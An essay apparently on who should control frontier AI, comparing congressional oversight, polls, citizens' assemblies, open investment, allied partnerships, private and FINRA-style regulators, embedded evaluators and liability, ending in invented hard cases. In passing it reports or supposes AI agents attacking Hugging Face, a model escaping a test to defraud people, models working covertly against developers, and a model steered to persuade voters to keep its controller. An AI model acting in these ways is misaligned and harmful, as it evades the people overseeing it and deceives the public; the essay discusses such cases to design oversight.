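Legislators need information to direct an agency. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to watch an agency. "Police patrols" look for trouble by examining a sample of the agency's work, while "fire alarms" are complaints from people whom the agency has harmed. Congress prefers alarms because they take less of its members' time. Alarms work well for pensions, because a pensioner notices when a cheque doesn't arrive, but nobody outside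 an AI developer notices when a model fails a safety test and the company keeps quiet. Wiblin wants Congress to ask the companies under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether any safety results were too embarrassing to publish.

Government agencies also keep secrets from voters. For example, the government never publicly explained the technical basis for its June order against Anthropic's models, so voters could not tell whether the order had protected the public or was a mistake.

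The main obstacle to the agency's control of the developer is technical difficulty. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and during that week an inspector could not have learned of it from the company.

The speed of AI development makes it harder for voters to control AI through the representatives they elect. In November 2026, a single issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, *AI #195*, listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Americans had just elected a Congress and will not elect another until November 2028, when those models will probably be long obsolete.

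Voters cannot decide on each model, but their representatives can choose what happens when nobody has decided. The law can let developers release a model unless an agency objects, or it can require them to get permission first. Requiring permission is much safer when a democracy decides slowly, because a model stays unreleased until the agency approves it, but the public will also wait longer for useful models.

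### Whose votes should count

Even a perfect chain would carry the wishes of only one country's voters. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 American presidential election, less than 2% of the world's population, and the winner received about 77 million votes, or less than 1%. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) objects to a few companies and two governments setting the terms of AI development for everybody else.

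The all-affected principle holds that people whose lives a decision shapes should have a say in it. Robert Dahl defended a version of it in *After the Revolution?* (1970). Taken literally, it gives too many people a say. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer may matter a great deal to all of them, but they don't get to vote on whom she marries. A developer could likewise argue that outsiders shouldn't get a vote on a model that it built and owns. But the rejected men had no right to marry her, whereas people do have a right not to be killed by an AI or ruled by a dictator with its help. The principle is more plausible if it covers only decisions that threaten people's lives, rights or livelihoods.

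In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin identifies a deeper problem with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, so nobody can use the result to choose the voters. A farmer in Peru may lose her livelihood or her life if Americans vote to build superhuman AI, but she may never notice if they vote to ban it. Goodin concludes that the principle should include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. This is about right for superhuman AI, though it seems absurdly broad for most policies.

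Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision. Everyone has one life at stake in the risk of extinction from superhuman AI, which supports giving everyone in the world an equal vote on whether to build it. Stakes in other decisions are less equal. For example, whether an American hospital may use a model to read X-rays matters mainly to its patients and staff.

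A narrower principle gives a vote only to people who must obey the laws. It fits ordinary government well and would let Americans make American AI law by themselves. But a country with the only superhuman AI could dictate to foreigners without passing a law that applies to them, and the principle would then exclude the people who most needed a vote.

Global voting would give American voters about 4% of the votes on what American companies may do, which they are very unlikely to accept. It would also have to include people who cannot vote freely at home. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) counts 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, so if each government voted on behalf of its population, autocratic rulers would control many of the votes.

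### What polls show

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares the wording of five national polls about the pace of AI development, by The Economist/YouGov, AP-NORC, Quinnipiac University, CBS News/YouGov and Fox News.

| Poll in 2026 | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly |
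| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should AI companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Should AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
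| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |

In polls taken within two weeks of each other, 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents and 55% of CBS's wanted companies to stop or slow AI development. The pollsters recruited different samples, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac asked about a pause and included a reason for it and an end point, while CBS asked only about the speed of development. A government could honestly cite the first poll as overwhelming support for a pause, or the second as evidence that the country is divided.

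Wiblin says that Democrats and Republicans feel roughly the same about AI. Their views lean in a similar direction, but Democrats' views are stronger. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats wanted to stop or slow down AI, compared with 41% of Republicans.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in October, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% wanted to pause AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place.

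A RAND survey reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) covered who should be in control, which none of these questions did. The researchers questioned 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the national population. Respondents first rated how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, "those that rival or exceed human levels of capability". About 78% chose 6 or more out of 10, and 48% chose 10.

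The survey then asked respondents whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, no oversight necessary, or none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above." Among those who chose a substantive option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

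The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean that people distrusted everybody on the list. A good proposal might persuade people who are undecided, but people who distrust every option might resist any controller. Some evidence supports each interpretation. People who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to choose one of the listed controllers, which suggests that many of the others hadn't thought about it. But *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or industry, and RAND's list contained no independent body.

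The second question did not offer a trust, and it left out "a non-profit organization", which the first question had mentioned as a possible overseer. The survey therefore can't show whether Americans would prefer a public-interest trust to a government or a partnership. The second question was also about operating AI rather than overseeing it, and someone could reasonably want a company to run the system and a government to inspect it.

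In the statistical analysis, with other factors held constant, each extra point in people's rating of the importance of monitoring multiplied their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 1.23 (e^0.208). The odds were therefore about 2.8 times as high at a rating of 10 as at a rating of 5. People who worried more about Chinese leadership leaned towards the US government and private firms. An American president who wanted to share control with other countries would therefore find some public support, but might lose it by presenting AI as a race with China.

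### How an assembly chosen by lot works

A citizens' assembly involves fewer people than a poll but gives them weeks or months to consider a question that poll respondents may have thought about for only a few seconds. The organisers invite randomly chosen households, then hold a second lottery among those who accept to select a group that matches the population by age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion. Members usually receive payment and help with childcare. They question experts and campaigners from several sides, discuss the evidence in small groups with a trained facilitator, and vote on recommendations. The aim, according to *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, is to give everybody a roughly equal chance of taking part.

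In practice, the chance of selection is equal only among people willing to attend. Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 invitations in 2019, and about 1,750 people (6%) accepted. The second lottery, among those who accepted, corrected for age and education but could not correct for willingness to spend several weekends discussing policy.

Small assemblies can also misrepresent the public's view by chance when opinion is closely divided. If 55% of the public would support a pause after studying it, a random group of 150 would produce a majority for it only about 87% of the time. A group of 1,000 would do so 99.9% of the time. A recommendation that passes by 80 votes to 70 therefore deserves much less weight than one that passes by 120 to 30.

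DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 such bodies worldwide. The better-known ones have had very different results.

| Assembly | Members | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004, on the voting system | 160 | 57.7% of voters backed its plan in a referendum that required 60% |
| Ireland, 2016–17, on abortion | 99 | 66% voted in a referendum to lift the constitutional ban |
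| France, 2019–20, on climate | 150 | The government adopted some proposals and weakened or dropped others |
| Global Assembly, 2021, on climate | 100 | It presented a declaration at the UN climate conference, which had no duty to act on it |
| European Union, 2026, on democratic resilience | About 150 | It gave the European Commission 23 recommendations as advice |

The Irish assembly helped politicians settle a question they had avoided for years. It worked because the government wanted an answer and the constitution required a referendum to change the law. But Irish voters don't automatically approve what an assembly suggests. In March 2024 they heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that had grown out of a later assembly, although the government had changed the wording.

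The French convention met over seven weekends and made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the members later gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

The European panel's subjects included AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission will let the panel's recommendations "inform" its work, which commits it to very little.

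### Landemore's global assembly

The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a citizens' assembly on AI that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both developers and national governments (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, September 2026).

Landemore and Tang start their argument from the stag hunt, a game theory problem that comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter settles for a hare only for fear that someone else will leave first. They compare the stag to a slower race that gives everyone time to make AI safe, and the hare to a temporary lead.

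Suppose two developers each gain 4 if both slow down. One that races gains 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gains nothing. If a developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, its expected gain from slowing down is 4p, which exceeds the 3 from racing when p is above 75%. With four rivals, all of whom must slow down, each would have to be about 93% likely to do so (0.93⁴ ≈ 0.75). The developers therefore need good evidence about one another rather than a world government to force them. Landemore and Tang think such evidence requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators who are hired by the developers and apply the developers' own risk thresholds would not reassure a rival government.

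If racing while the other side slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance cannot solve without penalties. A government that expects a lead in superhuman AI to give it a decisive advantage will think it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang reply, in effect, that a lead which might ruin everyone is not worth having. They may be right, but an assembly would have to convince the American and Chinese governments of that before it could help them trust each other.

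Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August, describes a possible three-stage global process. First, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. People from different countries would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Landemore would like the United Nations to convene the global assembly.

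Two company exercises suggest that parts of citizen control can work. In 2022, Meta ran an online forum in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for an Anthropic model, which was less biased in some areas than the standard model. But in both cases the company chose the questions, could ignore the answers, and did not ask the public whether it should stop developing the technology.

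The first stage has a serious conflict of interest because the chatbots belong to the companies whose work the process is meant to restrain. Small changes to the questions could affect people's answers as much as the difference between Quinnipiac's wording and CBS's. Landemore acknowledges that models are not neutral, citing an Economist investigation that found many had more extreme values than the average person in the countries surveyed.

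The final assembly's membership would be an improvement on that of every existing forum. If 100 seats followed population, about 18 would go to India, 17 to China and 4 to the United States, whereas MacAskill's consortium would give India less than 1% of the equity and the United States 52%. However, Chinese members would have to speak freely about a technology their government considers vital. Because Beijing could punish them when they returned home, the American government might not believe what they said. Secret membership and secret ballots would help, but the Chinese government could still refuse to let the organisers recruit in China.

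The assembly would also have no means of enforcement. Landemore compares its constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce and many signatories break every day. She expects governments and companies to respect it because those that refuse could lose chips, joint research and reputation. But other governments would have to impose those penalties, and the assembly could not order them to. France's experience suggests that a government will dilute an assembly's advice if it dislikes it, and neither superpower has asked for this assembly's advice.

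An assembly held too early could also do harm. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that treated air pollution as important and climate change as a distant problem. Politicians might have cited its conclusions for decades. An AI assembly would therefore need to meet repeatedly.

Some critics think such proposals misunderstand democracy. *AI and Democratic Publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, urges researchers to pay less attention to temporary assemblies and more to lasting publics, and *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* describes real democracy as a struggle over power and resources. A union, for example, can still threaten to strike after an assembly has ended. This focus on power explains well why assemblies succeed or fail, because their advice matters when somebody with power needs it. But if AI does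 most of the work, strikes will no longer be a threat, and lasting organisations will need legal powers too.

A more modest plan, in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), would create a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans. After three months of training, they would serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models. Developers would have to train a model on one of these to win certain federal contracts, so the council would share in the right to set AI's aims. But a federal agency would vet the council's training material and analyse the candidate constitutions, so a president who controlled the agency could steer the council's choice.

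Citizens' assemblies are too slow to respond to a runaway agent, but *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that they could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. An assembly could also decide what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and engineers would then have to show that a model's risk stayed below that level.

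### Whether voters know enough

Most voters cannot judge whether an AI model or a bridge is safe, but they can say how much risk they accept from either and how much tax they will pay to reduce it. Experts have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. The head of a drug company may understand a medicine's side effects better than patients do, but is not entitled to decide which side effects patients should put up with.

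In a large group, the majority can also be more reliable than any one voter. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that this happens when voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 1,001 voters has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. But if each has a 45% chance, the majority is right only about 0.1% of the time. Condorcet's result therefore supports democracy only when voters know enough to do better than chance and don't all make the same mistake.

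An assembly improves the first condition by giving its members time and evidence. Ordinary people can produce detailed policy this way. Canadian assemblies recommended a new digital regulator, an ombudsperson and transparency rules for algorithms, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. AI is a harder subject because developers hold much of the evidence, and some of it, such as how a model could help someone make a weapon, is too dangerous to publish. The organisers could also bias the result by inviting only experts who agree with them, so each side should choose some of the experts.

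### When AI persuades the voters

The second condition is in more danger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and others, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

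These experiments may overstate how much AI could sway an election. Study participants agreed to have the conversation, but voters can end it whenever they like, and they also hear from the other side during a campaign. Persuading someone to donate once is also easier than changing how they vote months later. However, the studies tested models that were not superhuman at most intellectual work, and the most popular chatbots already have around a billion users each.

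A small effect on each voter would be enough. If an AI lowered each of Condorcet's 1,001 voters from a 55% chance of being right to 49%, the majority would be right only about 26% of the time. With a million voters, it would almost never be right. A large electorate protects against random mistakes but not against a persuader who pushes everyone in the same direction.

The worst case is an AI that influences votes about its own controller. A president or a company could instruct a model used by millions of people to argue selectively for keeping its current controller. Elections would still take place, but they would no longer work as a check. Outsiders should therefore be able to test how a model answers questions about its controller, and voters should have access to rival models from developers the controller does not run.

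A manipulator has to win over only 76 members of a 150-person assembly. However, nobody knows who the members will be until the lot is drawn, and organisers can keep their names private, bring them together in person and keep AI out of the room. It would be much harder to protect an electorate in these ways.

### Majorities that abuse their power

Even well-informed voters may want something terrible. In 2009, 57.5% of Swiss voters chose to ban new minarets, a restriction aimed at a religious minority. With an obedient superhuman AI, a majority could watch or punish an unpopular group without relying on officials and soldiers who might refuse.

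Voters who exclude others from the decision are just as dangerous. Swiss men voted by about two to one against women's suffrage in 1959 and did not accept it nationally until 1971. Landemore defends starting with an unrepresentative global consultation by arguing that early democracies excluded women and corrected this later. But excluded people have often won the vote because the country needed their work, taxes or military service. If AI removes those needs, people excluded at the start may never be able to win a say.

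These dangers are a much stronger argument against letting a majority command a superhuman AI than against letting it block one. A majority that wrongly blocks a model may do serious harm, such as denying sick people a cure, but it can change its mind. Court-enforced rights can protect minorities from many of the commands a majority might give.

Requiring a supermajority also helps, but it isn't enough. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's consent, after the police had arrested many opposition members. Germany's postwar constitution forbids any majority, however large, to abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. A constitution could protect future votes on superhuman AI in the same way, if the AI's operators would obey a court that enforced it.

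## Dividing control among several bodies

A court can protect future votes only if whoever commands the AI doesn't also command the court. The same reasoning applies to other kinds of control over superhuman AI. The six decision rights need not go to one controller, and a mixed arrangement would divide them among several bodies. In American aviation, for example, a manufacturer designs an aircraft, a federal agency certifies it, an airline decides where it flies, and a separate safety board investigates if it crashes.

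### Companies that anyone can invest in

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies build the AI, investors around the world own the companies, and the host country's government sets the rules. He thinks this roughly describes the present situation, so his paper is partly a case against nationalisation.

In his most detailed example, a single "AGI Corp" issues shares with one, ten or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The company could restrict the ten-vote and 1,000-vote shares to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and give founders the 1,000-vote shares. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government could still block a dangerous product or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or make foreigners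 sell their shares.

Foreign governments could help enforce that promise. In one design, several countries regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the data centres would shut down only if at least six countries stopped sending messages.

Bostrom argues that share ownership worldwide would be less unequal than an American national project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned a project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. This is a reasonable comparison of who gets the money, but the share classes in his proposal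 could make power much more concentrated. If the public held 900 million one-vote shares and the founders held one million 1,000-vote shares, the founders would get about 0.1% of the profits and 53% of the votes.

Bostrom's main argument is that politicians and wealthy investors who own shares would lose money if a government seized the company, so they would defend it. But they would also lose money if a regulator halted a dangerous training run, so they would presumably resist that too. Bostrom admits that owning shares is not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

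He intends the plan for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes superintelligent advisers will then help people design something better. The people in charge would have to rely on advice they could not check.

### A partnership of allies

Belfield proposes that governments and companies share the right to build. A US-led partnership would carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. It would start with a pilot project, increase investment depending on the results, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries.

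National regulators would hold other rights. Developers would at first have to notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually perhaps get permission, as companies do before launching a rocket. Operators of large data centres would report how their chips were used, and regulators could block a model's release if it did badly in independent tests. Treaties would extend these rules abroad through the international inspectorate and chip restrictions that Belfield also proposes.

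The partnership's weak point is that the American government would lead it and also appoint the regulator that approved its training runs. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power when the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. An allied partnership would need at least that much separation, and preferably some regulators whom the American president could not dismiss. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

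### Private regulators with a public licence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) would leave companies with most of the rights but give them an incentive to accept inspection. A public commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, which would audit it every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would remain liable for its own accidents, such as a model that escaped from a test and defrauded people.

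Developers might choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would lose its protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient body saves a developer $10 million a year, and that losing protection would cost it $200 million in expected lawsuits. The developer should choose a stricter body if the lenient one has more than a 5% chance of losing its licence that year. But revocation would also punish companies that had done nothing wrong, so the commission might hesitate to do it, and developers might expect that hesitation.

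Ball wants several bodies so that they can try different methods, including audits by AI. That seems sensible while nobody knows how best to test a model. Certification would reward careful developers with protection from lawsuits, but it is optional, so a reckless developer that lost its certificate could carry on training.

### An industry regulator on the model of FINRA

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar standards body for AI, funded mostly by the industry, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

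Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever its developer was based. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Altman praised the plan, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that he, Hassabis and Amodei had published remarkably similar prescriptions within five weeks. One difference is that Amodei wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with an aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a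 Cold War playbook*.

Mark Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, adds details that Hassabis leaves out. Every American frontier developer would have to join the body, whose staff would audit developers throughout training and use and test models that a company used only internally. A developer could appeal to the board, then to a supervising federal agency, and finally to a court. A charge on suppliers of computing power would fund the body, so that no single developer could threaten its budget. The money would also cover engineers at about $1 million a year each.

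Thomas relies on the board for independence, because the president can now dismiss the heads of supposedly independent federal agencies. Independent governors, who have no business ties to the industry, would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and only the board could remove its members. A new independent governor would need majority support from each group.

That last rule gives the industry a veto over who oversees it. On a board like FINRA's, with 12 independent governors and 10 from the industry, five industry governors could block every candidate. If three independent seats then fell vacant, industry governors would outnumber independent ones ten to nine. The law could prevent this by keeping independent governors in office until their successors take over, or by letting a court fill seats that stay empty too long.

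Industry funding raises a similar concern. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare it to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the companies whose bonds they rated. Those agencies lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what counts as safe. They also warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. They report that in July the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

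### Evaluators inside the companies

Thirty days of tests on a finished model can miss many problems that arose during training. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee, check whether the company followed its own safety rules, and report incidents (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

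Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. It has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture. METR may tell readers about the removals. But Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays and with which it already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

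OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unwelcome. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says their access is nothing like an employee's, since they cannot read internal Slack messages and can talk to only some staff.

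These terms are still better than earlier ones. In June, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In a pilot that began in July, METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their findings, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

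Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, other employees will probably be more careful about what they say.

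Six people cannot read everything, either. If each read one item a minute, they would have needed almost five 40-hour weeks to read the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged before and during the Hugging Face attack. In practice, they would need an AI to read most of it. They could publish anything alarming they found, but they could not stop the model.

### Who would hold which right

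The last column of the table assumes Thomas's stronger version of the FINRA-style regulator, with evaluators inside each company.

| Decision right | Open global investment | Allied partnership | Licensed private bodies | FINRA-style regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Companies, unless the host government halts them | The partnership, with regulators' approval | Companies | Companies, unless the regulator coordinates a slowdown |
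| Set aims | Companies, within the host government's rules | The partners | Companies; certified ones must meet a private body's standards | Companies, within the regulator's rules |
| Grant access | Companies; each government can restrict use in its own territory | The partners, after regulators approve a release | Companies | Companies, once a model has passed its tests |
| Inspect | The host government | National regulators and an international agency | The private body, which the commission audits | The regulator, the supervising agency and embedded evaluators |
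| Stop | Companies, the host government, or enough foreign key-holders together | The partners and regulators | Companies | Companies, or the supervising agency after a serious violation |
| Allocate gains | Shareholders worldwide, after tax | The partners | Companies, after tax | Companies, after tax |
| Residual control | Company boards, until the host government makes a new rule | The partners, probably with the United States dominant | Companies | Companies, until the regulator or its supervisor makes a new rule |

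### The case for leaving companies in charge

Companies already have to obey the general law, so one could leave them in control without creating a new body. Ball calls tort law, which lets people sue over harm, America's default way of governing frontier AI. Judges can adapt it to harms that have happened, whereas legislators have to guess which harms will occur. Companies also know their systems better than anyone else.

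The strongest reason is that a company has no police, army or courts. It has to persuade customers, who can go to a competitor. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic for criticising it, the company could defend itself in court because it was private. A mistaken regulator may last for decades, whereas a company can lose its business over its mistakes within a few years. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If so, driving a careful developer out of the field could make everyone less safe.

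Ball himself doubts that lawsuits are a good way to govern AI development. Most end in a settlement or dismissal, which gives other developers no guidance, and only about half of the compensation reaches the victims. Lawyers also tend to sue the richest company involved instead of the one most at fault.

The bigger problem with a superhuman AI is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion plans a training run with a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $20 billion, because it would be bankrupt after paying $2 trillion. A precaution that removed the risk for $30 billion would cost far less than the expected damage, but more than shareholders could expect to lose without it. If the accident killed everybody, nobody would be left to sue. General law is therefore a good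 way to control AI when the developer could pay for its worst failure. Here the developer would be $48 trillion short, and competition and customer choice would not make up the difference.

### Three hard cases

The following cases are invented and assume four controllers, all working as designed: a nationalised developer with an expert board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes; a consortium like MacAskill's, where the United States has 52% of the equity; an independent trust that holds one of the two keys to a private developer's model; and the FINRA-style regulator from the table.

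#### A model fails a safety test while a rival is four months behind

| Controller | Who decides | How fast | Who can object | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Staff or the president can stop; the board must approve going on | Minutes to stop, weeks to resume | Staff, through an appeals panel | The president replaces the board to keep the lead |
| Agency | Any founding government can stop; releasing the model needs a broad majority | Hours to stop, months to release | Other members | Members decide that the outside rival is the greater danger |
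| Trust | The trustees, by withholding their key | Days | The company, in court | Staff and customers leave for the rival |
| FINRA-style regulator | The regulator refuses to certify the model | Up to 30 days, and longer if the company appeals | The company, before the supervisor and then a court | Rivals on the board prolong the delay |

Suppose repairs take six months, and each model has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster if unrepaired and 1% if repaired. If both developers release their models unrepaired, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If only the leader waits for repairs, the chance falls to about 11%, and if both wait, it falls to about 2%. The leader should therefore wait even if its rival won't, but a controller that can also stop the rival reduces the risk much further.

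If the rival is also American, the regulator is better placed than the trust, because it can apply the same test to both companies. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a version of this in which one auditor tests several developers' models and all the developers agree to pause if any model fails. If the rival is Chinese, the regulator can keep its model off the American market but cannot stop the training run. Only an agency that China had joined could stop it without threats.

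Pauses of this kind happen. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) cites court testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, apparently without resistance. Nobody outside the company knows much about the reasons, or whether a rival was close behind.

The regulator has a conflict of interest that the other three bodies lack. Thomas expects developers to support enforcement because each wants its rivals to face scrutiny. Here, the leading developer's rivals would also gain from making it wait four months. Industry governors should therefore have no vote on whether a competitor's model has passed.

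#### A head of government orders its use against domestic opponents

| Controller | Who decides | How fast | Who can object | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | The president | Hours | Staff, courts and legislators, if they find out | The AI has replaced the people who would have refused |
| Agency | The United States alone, if the order counts as ordinary use | Days | Founders, who can use their kill switches | Allies that need American protection stay silent |
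| Trust | The company and trustees, if the job needs a new copy of the model | Days | Both, and the trust's enforcers | The government already runs a copy |
| FINRA-style regulator | Each developer the president asks | Days | Developers, their staff and evaluators | Another developer accepts the work |

The nationalised developer fails this test badly. Its board approves risky steps in development, but a president could still order a model the board had already approved to list the opposition's donors. To prevent this, the board would need a say over how the government used the AI, or the AI would have to refuse unlawful orders.

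Private developers can refuse to help with political repression, but having several makes it easier to find one that won't refuse. If each of five developers had an independent 80% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only 33% of the time. Bostrom hopes for a "dual veto", in which the company and the government each limit the other. This veto works better if every developer has to follow the same rule against political repression. The FINRA-style proposals deal mainly with cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that deceive people, so someone would have to add that rule. The supervising agency would have to approve it, and the president would control that agency.

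Embedded evaluators might notice the abuse, but the government would be a customer, and Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data. METR could say that it had left something out, which might alert journalists and courts, although a secret order could forbid METR to say anything.

The consortium works best if its foreign members are brave enough to oppose the president, who cannot dismiss them. But a kill switch in a shared data centre cannot shut down a copy of the AI on the government's own computers.

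#### A poor country asks for access to a medical breakthrough

Suppose the AI has designed a cheap cure for tuberculosis, and a country that cannot afford the asking price wants it.

| Controller | Who decides | How fast | Who can object | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | The president and Congress | Weeks to years | Taxpayers and drug companies | It demands political favours in return |
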